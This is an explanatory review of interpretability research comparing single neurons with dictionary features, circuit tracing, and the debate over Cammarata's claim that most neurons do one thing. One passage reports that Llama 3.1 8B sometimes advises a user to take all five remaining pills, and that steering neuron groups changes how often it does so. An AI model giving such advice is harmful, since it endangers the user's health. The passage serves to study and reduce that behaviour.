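The experiment used non-negative matrix factorisation instead of a sparse autoencoder. This method approximates the activations as sums of a few patterns, with no negative numbers. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues fitted ten patterns to the 300 images that activated the neuron most, then tested the pattern that was most often the strongest. This compares a neuron closely with one component of its behaviour, but it favours the dictionary, because the procedure selects a common theme from images that may have several. A fairer test for neurons might first group each neuron's images by which other neurons are active.

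Neurons did worse here even though participants saw only strongly activating images, whereas in the language-model study neurons became less clear mainly at weaker activations. The difference could come from the type of model, the dictionary or the judge. No study has yet given people the same task with the poles of gated neurons.

### Discoveries and artefacts

A low reconstruction error is not enough to tell which dictionary features are real, because a network can imitate a layer well with units that are almost entirely different from the layer's own. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed this by training gated MLPs of different sizes to imitate a layer of Gemma 3 4B. An MLP with 10,240 neurons, as many as the original, closely reproduced 73% of the original's neurons. One with 1,280 neurons reproduced fewer than 1% of them, but still captured about 85% of the variance in the layer's output.

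Initializing a transcoder with the neurons' directions had a similar effect. The share of its encoders that had a similarity above 0.5 to a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, while its reconstruction got only slightly worse. Training on reconstruction and sparsity evidently leaves many encoders undetermined, so a researcher can't assume that the model uses the ones a transcoder happens to learn.

Ablation is a better test, but it needs to include combinations of features. Earlier work traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder for that layer that write to the same small part of the residual stream. The decoders of 63 features closely matched neurons' output vectors, while those of the other 24 did not.

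| Transcoder features ablated | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The 24 others | No noticeable change |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 loosely matched features as artefacts of incomplete training. Yet ablating them together with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 45 points more than ablating the 63 alone. The 24 may carry part of the neurons' contribution that the 63 left out, in which case they would be redundant copies of real computation rather than spurious features. Ablating one group at a time can't reveal this redundancy.

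Phrase features are the strongest candidates for real features that single neurons don't capture, because small groups of neurons identify phrases almost perfectly and there is separate evidence that early layers compute them in superposition. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model represents phrases as the transcoder does. Training the same kind of transcoder on a transformer with random weights would be a useful check. If it learned nearly as many phrase features, they would mostly reflect the text and the architecture. The case for the dictionary would be much stronger if the transcoder learned few, and if ablating a phrase feature in the trained model changed what the model does with that phrase and little else.

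For features such as "red", a small combination of neurons is easier to trace than a new direction, because anyone can check whether those neurons are active and what each contributes. The most doubtful features appear in only one training run, remain close to their random starting point and have no effect when ablated, alone or with others. The great majority of features in the TopK transcoders appear in only one run, but tens of thousands in the JumpReLU transcoders appear in more than one, and nobody has yet established what those represent.

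## Tracing circuits through neurons

Even an easily interpreted neuron or dictionary feature can reveal little about how the model arrives at an answer. Circuit tracing is the search for a small set of units, and the connections between them, that together account for one behaviour. Researchers have mostly done this with learned dictionaries. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), for example, replaces a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers, and follows the computation through those features. Researchers favoured dictionaries partly because they believed circuits made of neurons would be far too large, but Arora and colleagues found that neurons can give circuits about as small as those made of SAE features.

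### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues' main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", a model should prefer "have" to "has". Let m be the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to find a circuit and 40 more to test it.

To test a circuit C, they leave its units alone and set every other unit to its average over a dataset, which is mean ablation. They then do the reverse and ablate only the circuit. Two scores summarise the results:

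faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

Here M is the whole model, M∖C is the model with the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every unit ablated. Each m is an average over the test sentences. Suppose the correct verb leads by 4 points in the whole model and by 0 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit gives a lead of 0.4, the completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name.

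The second score, completeness, can show that a circuit omits backup neurons. If two groups of neurons can each supply the whole lead, a circuit containing only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other group can still supply the lead without it.

Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two units. For a five-word sentence in Llama 3.1 8B, that makes about 2.3 million candidate units.

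### Before or after the down projection

Earlier circuit studies also compared dictionaries with "neurons", but these were usually the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, after the down projection. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before the down projection, and this change made their circuits about a hundred times smaller for similar scores.

They suspect the reason is that neurons have a privileged basis, while the output's coordinates are just the residual stream's axes. If a neuron's output vector has length 1 and is spread evenly over Llama's 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate receives 1/64 of the neuron's activation. Preserving this contribution takes one neuron or thousands of coordinates. The number of candidates can't explain the difference, because each layer has more neurons (14,336) than output coordinates.

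The importance scores fit this explanation. Scores for neurons varied more and had more outliers than scores for output coordinates, so a few neurons could account for more of the total. The most important neurons were also spread across the model's layers, while the most important output coordinates were concentrated in the last two.

### Finding the important neurons

Ablating millions of units one at a time would take too long, so researchers estimate their effects from gradients. The gradient ∂m/∂v is the rate at which m changes with a unit's activation v. Multiplying it by Δv, the difference in v between the singular and plural sentences, gives a rough estimate of the unit's effect.

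The estimate can be badly wrong if the gradient changes along the way. Suppose m = ReLU(v − 1), and v rises from 0 to 2. The true change in m is 1, but the gradient at v = 2 is 1, so the estimate is 2. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient over n steps between the two activations:

effect ≈ Δv · (1/n) Σ ∂m/∂v, measured at each step.

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is correct. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, each of which requires a backward pass, which computes gradients from the output back through the layers. With this method, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits.

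They closed the remaining gap with RelP, which needs only one backward pass. RelP runs the model normally, then freezes its nonlinearities before computing gradients. SiLU(z) equals z times 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and RelP treats the second factor as a constant. It also holds constant the attention weights and the number by which normalisation divides the stream. The only remaining nonlinearity is the product of the gate and up projections in each neuron.

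RelP halves the gradients through that product so that the credit passed back through a layer isn't doubled. In the earlier example with g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is about 5.3. Without the halving, multiplying each projection by its gradient gives about 5.3 each for the gate and up projections, which is twice the activation in total.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Arora and colleagues measured these scores on the original model, so the frozen version could affect which neurons they chose but couldn't inflate the scores. They also applied RelP to the SAEs, where it helped slightly for those trained on MLP outputs but not for those trained on the residual stream.

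The comparison favored SAEs in one respect, because an SAE circuit could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit. This let the circuit use information that the dictionary had failed to capture, even though nobody can interpret that information.

The main findings also held when Arora and colleagues chose neurons from single sentences instead of matched pairs, and when they set the activations of ablated units to zero instead of to their averages. In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, circuits of neurons were again about a hundred times smaller than circuits of output coordinates and competitive with circuits of SAE features. Widening the SAE for the 2B model from about 16,000 to 65,000 features made little difference.

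### From Dallas to Austin

A small circuit is useful only if people can understand it. To test whether people could understand theirs, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Anthropic researchers had already studied a Claude model using the same kind of question. With a cross-layer transcoder, they found separate features for the steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

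Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons in Llama that were each credited with at least 0.5% of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens. They picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions were especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups that matched those in the Claude study. They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | What the descriptions mention | Did steering change the top answer? |
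|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The word "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | The word "state" in English or several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | — | Yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | "Capital" in all four | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", for one of the three | Yes |

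The changes mostly made sense. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model answer with the capital of another state. The failure of the "state" group could mean that other neurons compensated for it, or that the model can get from Dallas to Austin without the general idea of a state.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group, automatically described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a large effect on its own. Arora and colleagues varied its strength from zero to twice its normal value in 50 questions about different cities. In most of them, changing this neuron alone could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". By contrast, Huang and colleagues had found no task in GPT-2 XL on which swapping a single neuron changed the answer. The models and interventions differ, but the result shows that some single neurons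 have large effects. It is also more convincing than the results for the six groups, because it holds across many questions.

### How much the researchers chose by hand

The Dallas circuit is less complete than it looks. The 23 neurons are only 9% of the 257, and Arora and colleagues chose them partly because their descriptions made sense. Searching 257 descriptions for words such as "capital" and "Texas" will probably produce a coherent explanation. Steering guards against this, but they tested only whether steering the groups changed the answer, not how much of the model's behaviour the 23 neurons preserve by themselves. Comparing the 23 neurons with random groups of the same size from the other 234 would show how special they are.

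Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every task, at many token positions. This was reasonable because these neurons are always active. Without a matched sentence for comparison, RelP multiplies the gradient by the whole activation, so an always-active neuron gets credit even for the constant part of its activation. But in a task where the model had to infer a user's gender, six of the 12 neurons each received credit for roughly 6% to 14% of the output score, far above the 0.5% needed to enter a circuit. If later layers depend on these constant contributions, a full explanation of the answer has to include them.

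The connections are harder to simplify than the neurons. Starting with the 1,000 most important neurons for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%, which is too many to read in a diagram. Because RelP freezes the attention weights, the circuit also doesn't explain why the model attends to "Dallas".

The tasks are also simple. Agreement is a choice between two verb forms, and the capital questions all have the same wording and a short answer. These tests are a good way to compare neurons with SAE features, but they are weak evidence that a few hundred neurons could account for a long argument or a piece of code.

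### Automating the interpretation

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system of the same name that automates the grouping and description of neurons to address several of these problems. The system first builds two profiles of each neuron for every prompt. One records how much of the neuron's activation comes from each earlier token, and the other records how much the neuron contributes to each of the most likely next tokens.

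These profiles include distant causes and effects that a list of top-activating tokens can miss. In Llama, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier position than the one where the model made the prediction.

ADAG then compares every pair of neurons by taking the cosine similarity of their input profiles and of their output profiles, setting negative values to zero, and combining the two with a harmonic mean. The harmonic mean of 0.9 and 0.1 is only 0.18, whereas the ordinary average is 0.5, so two neurons are grouped together only if they respond to similar tokens and have similar effects. With 64 groups for the capitals task, almost no pair within a group had completely opposite effects, compared with 10.3% of pairs for k-means, a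 standard grouping method. The groups still overlapped a lot, with a silhouette score of only 0.19, where 1 means clearly separate groups and around 0 means overlapping ones. A researcher still has to choose the number of groups.

Language models then describe each group's inputs and outputs. On eight groups that people had put together for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs predicted the profiles about as well as a human expert's, with an average correlation of 0.77 against 0.78. The automatic descriptions of outputs did better than the expert's, at 0.81 against 0.65, partly because ADAG kept the best of 20 automatic descriptions for each group.

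The full system recovered the main steps of the Dallas circuit without anyone selecting neurons. Llama normally assigns "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Ablating "Dallas Texas" reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma", the first word of Oklahoma City, to 22.1%. Ablating most of the other groups had little effect, and some had labels naming unrelated places, such as "Hawaii Hilo".

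Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a more realistic problem. In the prompt, a user in a hurry has five pills left, can't remember which to take next, and complains that the model's earlier advice was ridiculous. Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. The researchers used more than 150 variants of this prompt to sort the neurons into 20 groups. They then changed each group's activations on the original prompt, for which 28% of Llama's replies had been harmful.

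| Group's label | Neurons | Harmful replies with the group at zero | Harmful replies with the group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 38 | 56% | 38% |

The results for the first two groups are strong, because each worked in both directions and their importance across the prompt variants correlated with how often those variants produced harmful advice. However, switching off the first group raised the share of incoherent replies from 5% to 21%. The other two groups also matter, but their labels are misleading. Removing the group labeled as deflecting unsafe requests eliminated harmful replies, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what one would expect from their labels.

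Larger models had similar problems with labels. In Qwen3 32B, ablating a group called "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" in the Dallas question from nearly 100% to 1%. The group seems to represent capitals in general, so its label was far too narrow.

Addition shows the limits of ablating one group of neurons at a time. When Llama calculates 18 + 24, one group is active when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. But neither ablating nor doubling any single group changed the top answer from 42. The model apparently combines partial information from many groups, much as it does when recalling some facts, so an explanation has to cover several groups.

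A later paper, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026), skips the profiles and gives the units' descriptions to a language model, which sorts them into groups. This method found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Any errors in the descriptions carry over to the groups.

### Why small circuits can contain polysemantic neurons

The neurons in a small circuit need not be monosemantic, as the two-neuron rotated code from the first section shows. French text gives activations of (0.71, 0.71), and Python code gives (0.71, −0.71). Suppose the model only has to tell French texts from Python texts, with equal numbers of each. Neuron 1 is always 0.71, so setting it to its average changes nothing. Neuron 2 averages 0, so setting it to its average removes the entire difference. Neuron 2 alone is a perfect circuit, with a faithfulness of 1 and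 a completeness of 0, even though both features are distributed over both neurons.

Subject-verb agreement is a similar task, comparing singular with plural while keeping nearly everything else the same, so it can't show what a neuron responds to in other text. When Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 units for one of the templates, they found some neurons with clear roles, including one whose positive pole fires on plural nouns in several languages. But another important neuron fires on the English word "it" at one pole and on various Russian nouns and pronouns at the other. Even the Dallas group includes a neuron that responds mainly to Houston.

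Their study of addition is an even clearer example. For each possible last digit, they found at least one neuron whose contribution predicted well whether a sum ended in that digit. One neuron's contribution separated sums ending in 7 from other sums almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99, but its automatic description is about years such as 2017 and 1797. Another neuron identified sums ending in 1 with an AUC of 0.999, but its description is about the word "and" before a list.

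These matches are unlikely to be accidents of searching through so many neurons. When Arora and colleagues looked for neurons that tracked the sum's remainder after division by 3, 7 or 9, which has no simple connection with the sum's last digit, they found none with a high AUC. The neurons help with addition, but they evidently do other things too.

The neuron for 7 may have a single effect despite its varied inputs. In the example years, it fires on the token just before the final 7, so in both settings it could be promoting numbers that end in 7. It would then resemble the neuron that promotes "John" after both password crackers and Gospels. Circuit tracing mainly measures what neurons contribute, so a circuit can be small and interpretable even if its neurons respond to a confusing mixture of texts.

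Circuit size also depends on the task. A model with perfectly monosemantic neurons would still need a large circuit for a question that involves hundreds of features. As *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) argues, a circuit that holds only for particular inputs is a poor basis for general claims about a model. To find out whether a neuron in the Dallas circuit has only one role, researchers have to examine it on text unrelated to capitals.

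## How many neurons in large language models do one thing

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Three years earlier, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of an older model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, calls the new claim a working hypothesis. The essay begins with image models because the field's belief that neurons mix several jobs started with them.

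### The cat-and-car neuron

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) drew what became the standard examples of polysemanticity and superposition from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier. Neuron 4e:55 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elsewhere in the network, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons.

Cammarata now believes that neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article about his essay on the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, researchers had misread the neuron because they relied on feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The training photographs included many cats and dogs, so the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur that weren't needed to activate the neuron.

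Cammarata changed the method by making the artificial images activate the network much as real photographs do, and by looking at what suppresses the neuron as well as what excites it. Fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of fireboats excited neuron 4e:55, while round faces, balls and wheels suppressed it. "V shape" is a better description than "cats and cars" because it also covers images unrelated to either.

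The dog neurons turned out to detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. Tracing gradients and ablating connections showed that this signal feeds later circuits for both cars and dogs. According to Cammarata, no later neuron uses a combination of dog neurons to recover a car feature, although he and Chris Olah had originally thought that the network stored the feature this way. He also knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

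### Retraining the image model

Cammarata attributes the difficulty of interpreting InceptionV1's deep layers to architectural flaws that overloaded the later layers, rather than to superposition, and says weak tools made the problem look worse. To test this, Cammarata retrained the model with improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep networks learn, keeping its size and training data the same. According to 雷峰网, researchers had once considered only about 5% of the last layer's neurons interpretable. In the improved model, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret.

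Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and they were broadly interpretable at every size. The smaller models had coarser neurons. For instance, a small model might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Another experiment reduced one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. The network has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass the narrow layer. All ten neurons were interpretable, although they should have responded to mixtures of unrelated features if a shortage of neurons were enough to cause superposition. One responded to curves and rings, and served the same function as ten earlier detectors for curves at different angles.

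These results are good evidence that a network can respond to a lack of space by making its features coarser, but weaker evidence against superposition in general. In the toy model by Elhage and colleagues, superposition appears only when features are sparse, but curves are very common in photographs. A classifier's last layer also has an easier task than a language model's layers, since it only has to distinguish 1,000 classes. The evidence that language models distribute two-word phrases over many early neurons doesn't depend on either image example.

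### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. A neuron starts with one job, extends it to related ones, and then extends those in turn. One language-model neuron began by detecting the letters "iy". During training it also started to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", where those two letters are never side by side. Someone who saw only the first and last steps would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step makes sense.

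Under superposition, a network could have combined its features in many almost equally good ways, so researchers learn almost nothing about two features from the fact that they share a neuron. If the cause is recursive generalisation instead, the two features share a neuron for a reason that researchers can discover.

An explanation like this, written afterwards, is hard to prove wrong because people can connect almost any two things by a chain of plausible steps. In an example from 雷峰网, a neuron for canola flowers extends to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

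Watching a neuron during training partly guards against imagining connections between its responses, because it shows the order in which they appeared. Cammarata did this with the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least legible neurons that could be found. As training went on, these neurons began responding to new inputs that were reasonably related to the earlier ones. In a stricter test, judges would rate how closely related a set of inputs is without knowing whether the inputs came from one neuron or from two chosen at random. If the judges saw no difference, the researchers probably imagined the chains of related inputs.

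### The estimate for Qwen3-32B

An estimated 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for mixture-of-experts models and for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

The 90% figure is the share of poles with one main job, not the share of neurons that do one thing. A neuron with one job at each pole usually has two jobs, because its poles respond to different inputs. If a neuron's two poles were independent, about 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole.

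Cammarata cautions that the figure comes from preliminary audits and changes with layer depth, the treatment of weak activations and the definition of "one thing". When Cammarata considered only strong activations, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, but the samples were small. Cammarata doesn't think a single score is very important, and kept the figure because early readers felt lost without a rough number.

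The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models, tools and standards, and the older one concerns whole neurons, so the rise doesn't measure how much more interpretable language models have become.

### Praise and objections

The essay quickly became famous. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, praised it and that a researcher there called it a "major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had recently held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore has a commercial stake in the thesis, which is a good reason for outside researchers to repeat the audits.

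Other researchers were unconvinced. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three objections:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before.
- Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' inner workings that researchers understand at less than 0.01%, and objected that the essay misleads the public about the state of the field.
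- Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the big picture.

Nanda also thinks the claim uses "readable" too loosely, according to International Business Times UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

Cammarata's 90% refers to neurons with one main job, and Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much of a model's inner workings can be explained, so both figures could be right. A researcher needs only a good description of a neuron to say that it has one main job. Explaining the model's inner workings also requires knowing why each neuron has its job, how its connections produce it and how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. In the subject-verb agreement task, for example, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to preserve most of a simple behaviour. Even a circuit of 200 poles would contain about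 20 without a single main job if Cammarata's estimate held for it.

Cammarata conceded that some people had taken the claims too far and that the work isn't a full solution. Cammarata also said that it's still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and that more technical results would follow.

### What the companion study measured

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published those results on 10 November in their study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The study described three ways neurons could have turned out to be bad units. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might fire strongly on inputs that no short description covers, or their descriptions might be too vague to predict when they fire.

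Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter for each token. In each layer of this mixture-of-experts model, the router selects experts with a total of 4,096 neurons per token. When they kept only the 320 strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the loss rose by 2.9%.

A small average rise in loss can include a large rise on a few tokens. If the whole rise came from 2.9% of tokens, and those tokens had started with average loss, their loss would have doubled. The small average rise is good evidence that weak activations matter little for most text, but they could still be important in rare situations.

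Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each activation of a neuron and which later neurons it affects. These neurons and their connections form a subcircuit. The researchers clustered each neuron's subcircuits, grouping firings with similar causes and effects into what they call modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode with far more causal influence than the rest. For example, one neuron responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

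This is a better way to define a neuron's jobs than asking whether its top texts seem related, because it depends on what the network does. But the number of modes still depends on how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one. For example, the Llama neuron that promotes "John" probably activates for different reasons in the prompts about a password cracker and a Gospel, but has the same immediate effect in both. It would tend to have two modes if its activations were clustered by cause, but only one if they were clustered by effect.

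"The majority" is also a weaker claim than 90%. The two studies used different models and definitions, so the companion study supports Cammarata's general view but does not confirm the 90% figure.

### How accurate are the descriptions?

AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

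A judge can easily tell passages that make a neuron fire from random text, even when the neuron's description is too broad. Suppose a neuron fires only on "Wednesday", but its description is "days of the week". Half the test passages make it fire, and the other half are random text, of which one in 20 names some other day. The judge would recognise every passage that makes the neuron fire and wrongly accept 5% of the others, for an accuracy of 97.5%. The test would need passages chosen to mention other days, such as Tuesday and Thursday, to expose the error. Huang and colleagues used similar near misses on GPT-2 XL, and even the best descriptions did badly.

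A description could get the same score while leaving out a second job that accounts for a tenth of the neuron's firings in the test. If the judge never accepted a random passage by mistake, it could miss 10% of the passages that make the neuron fire and still score 95%.

The simulation test is harder. The judge used the description to estimate the neuron's activation at each token where the neuron is strongly active, and Tigges and colleagues replaced the real activations with these estimates. Ablating the neuron had raised the model's loss, and the estimates reversed 73% of the part of that increase that could be reversed. Because the test measures the effect on the model's predictions, a description that confuses Wednesday with other days should lose points.

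The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that many descriptions capture a real cause of the neuron's strongest activations and work on text the researchers hadn't collected. A description can pass this test and still be incomplete, because the agents only need to use one of the things the neuron responds to.

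### Neurons against random directions

None of these scores alone proves that neurons are better units than arbitrary directions. Szegedy and colleagues found that random directions in image models seemed just as interpretable as single units, and Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same in BERT.

Tigges and colleagues use random directions as baselines in their analysis of neurons' computations, putting them through the same tests as the neurons. The conclusions this comparison supports depend on which activations the tests include.

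Suppose a direction is an equal mixture of two neurons, one that responds to French and one that responds to baseball. French text activates the first neuron at up to 10, and baseball text activates the second at up to 4. Along the mixture, French text reaches 7.1 and baseball text reaches 2.8. A researcher who looked only at the strongest activations would see French text and call the mixture a French unit, so it would seem as interpretable as the French neuron.

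If neurons and mixtures look equally interpretable at their strongest activations, that therefore wouldn't prove that neurons are arbitrary units. Comparing them over the whole range of activations is more informative, because the mixture's response to baseball would show up among its weaker activations. Bau and colleagues looked beyond the few images that produced the strongest activations, and found that single units were clearly more interpretable than rotated ones.

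The sparsity result is easier to interpret, since a change of axes usually destroys sparsity. Imagine that only one of 4,096 neurons is active, and that a rotation spreads its activation evenly over 4,096 new directions. Keeping the 320 strongest neurons preserves the whole activation, while keeping 320 of the new directions preserves only 7.8% of its squared length. If a few neurons carry most of the information the model uses, arbitrary axes should do much worse. That difference would show that the neuron axes are special, but not that each neuron does one thing, because a sparse code can still use polysemantic neurons.

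### A smaller share but a larger number

Goodfire's sparsity figures came from a single model. On 28 November, inneratom-ai published tests of 23 open models, ranging from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every neuron is available for every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. For each model, the team measured how few neurons it could keep per token without the loss rising by more than 2.9%.

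In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
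| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

These numbers show that a complete account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a simple description. Explaining one behaviour is a smaller task, and the circuits that Arora and colleagues found contained only a few hundred neurons. The numbers don't measure how many jobs each neuron has, because a passage has many properties at once, and even a model with perfectly monosemantic neurons would need many of them to represent those properties. A larger model might also represent more properties.

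The team also recalculated Goodfire's result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This model has a shared expert that is active for every token, and Tigges and colleagues left all of its neurons on. Including these neurons in the count raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. When inneratom-ai instead ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss limit.

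### How much of the selectivity comes from the router?

Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model could look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron would respond to both French and baseball, but the router never sends text about baseball to its expert. In a sample of the text the expert receives, the neuron appears to respond only to French.

inneratom-ai found signs of this in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only if the team measured them on the tokens that the router had sent. They then ignored the router and grouped the same tokens with k-means. The neurons looked almost as selective within these groups, so much of their apparent cleanness came from sorting the tokens beforehand.

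In one sense, the neuron in the example does only one thing, because it never receives baseball text in the working model. But this depends on the router as well as the neuron, so a description of the neuron might fail if unusual text changed the routing.

It is unclear how far this objection applies to Goodfire's model. The team hadn't run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the current token. The objection also can't explain the 90% estimate, which comes from Qwen3-32B, a dense model with no router.

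### Would the descriptions hold on unusual text?

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used. The choice of text also matters because interpretability is supposed to help people explain and anticipate behaviour that surprises them. Descriptions that work on familiar text aren't enough for that. A simple standard would be whether an explanation helps us predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

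The post suggests testing neurons on five kinds of text:

- prompts with a new pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated decision problem
- random words and phrases
- "glitch" tokens and sequences, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts, constitutions and other texts that developers emphasise late in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts.

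This objection has precedent, since coordinates in BERT seemed to have different meanings in different datasets. It is also hard to answer by testing on more ordinary text, because a neuron's response to jailbreaks could be absent from a large sample of web pages or too rare to affect an average score. The text that Goodfire's agents wrote only partly answers the objection, because they wrote it to match a description, and the objection concerns inputs that a description leaves out.

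A neuron's failure on random words wouldn't necessarily be evidence for superposition. The neuron could do one thing on nearly all of the training data and still respond unpredictably to random words, because training never penalised those responses. Dictionary features and probes could fail in the same way, so a fair test would include them too.

### Three choices behind the percentage

Researchers can agree on how a neuron responds to every input and still disagree about whether it does one thing. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the time. The table uses invented numbers for a similar neuron that also responds to recipes, an unrelated topic.

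| Text | Tokens | Activation | Share of all firings | Share of firings above 5 | Share weighted by activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Titanic | 100 | 10 | 10% | 100% | 40% |
| Other voyages | 300 | 3 | 30% | 0% | 36% |
| Steam engines | 200 | 2 | 20% | 0% | 16% |
| Recipes | 400 | 0.5 | 40% | 0% | 8% |

Whether this neuron does one thing depends on how its firings are counted and how broadly a concept is defined. If only activations above 5 count, it responds only to the Titanic. If every firing counts equally, it is polysemantic, and recipes are its most common subject. If "travel and technology in the age of steam" is one concept, the first three rows belong together and account for 60% of the firings and 92% of the total activation, so the neuron detects that broader theme, with some exceptions.

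Even a threshold that seems high can include a lot of unrelated text. 3% of a neuron's activations are above its 97th percentile, so if one token in 10,000 is about the Titanic, at most one in 300 of the tokens above that threshold can be about it. A cut-off at half of the neuron's maximum activation could leave almost only tokens about the Titanic. Cammarata is wary of imposing one standard on all neurons and prefers to trust the sparsity and range that each has learned. This accounts for differences between neurons but makes a percentage harder for other researchers to reproduce.

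The definition of a concept is just as flexible. Cammarata mentions the question of whether closely related idioms in two languages are one thing or two, but argues that why they share a neuron matters more. Whether a neuron does one thing also depends on whether we judge it by its inputs or by its contribution to the output. Judging by contribution to the output, Shone and Dunlap found two unrelated concepts in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

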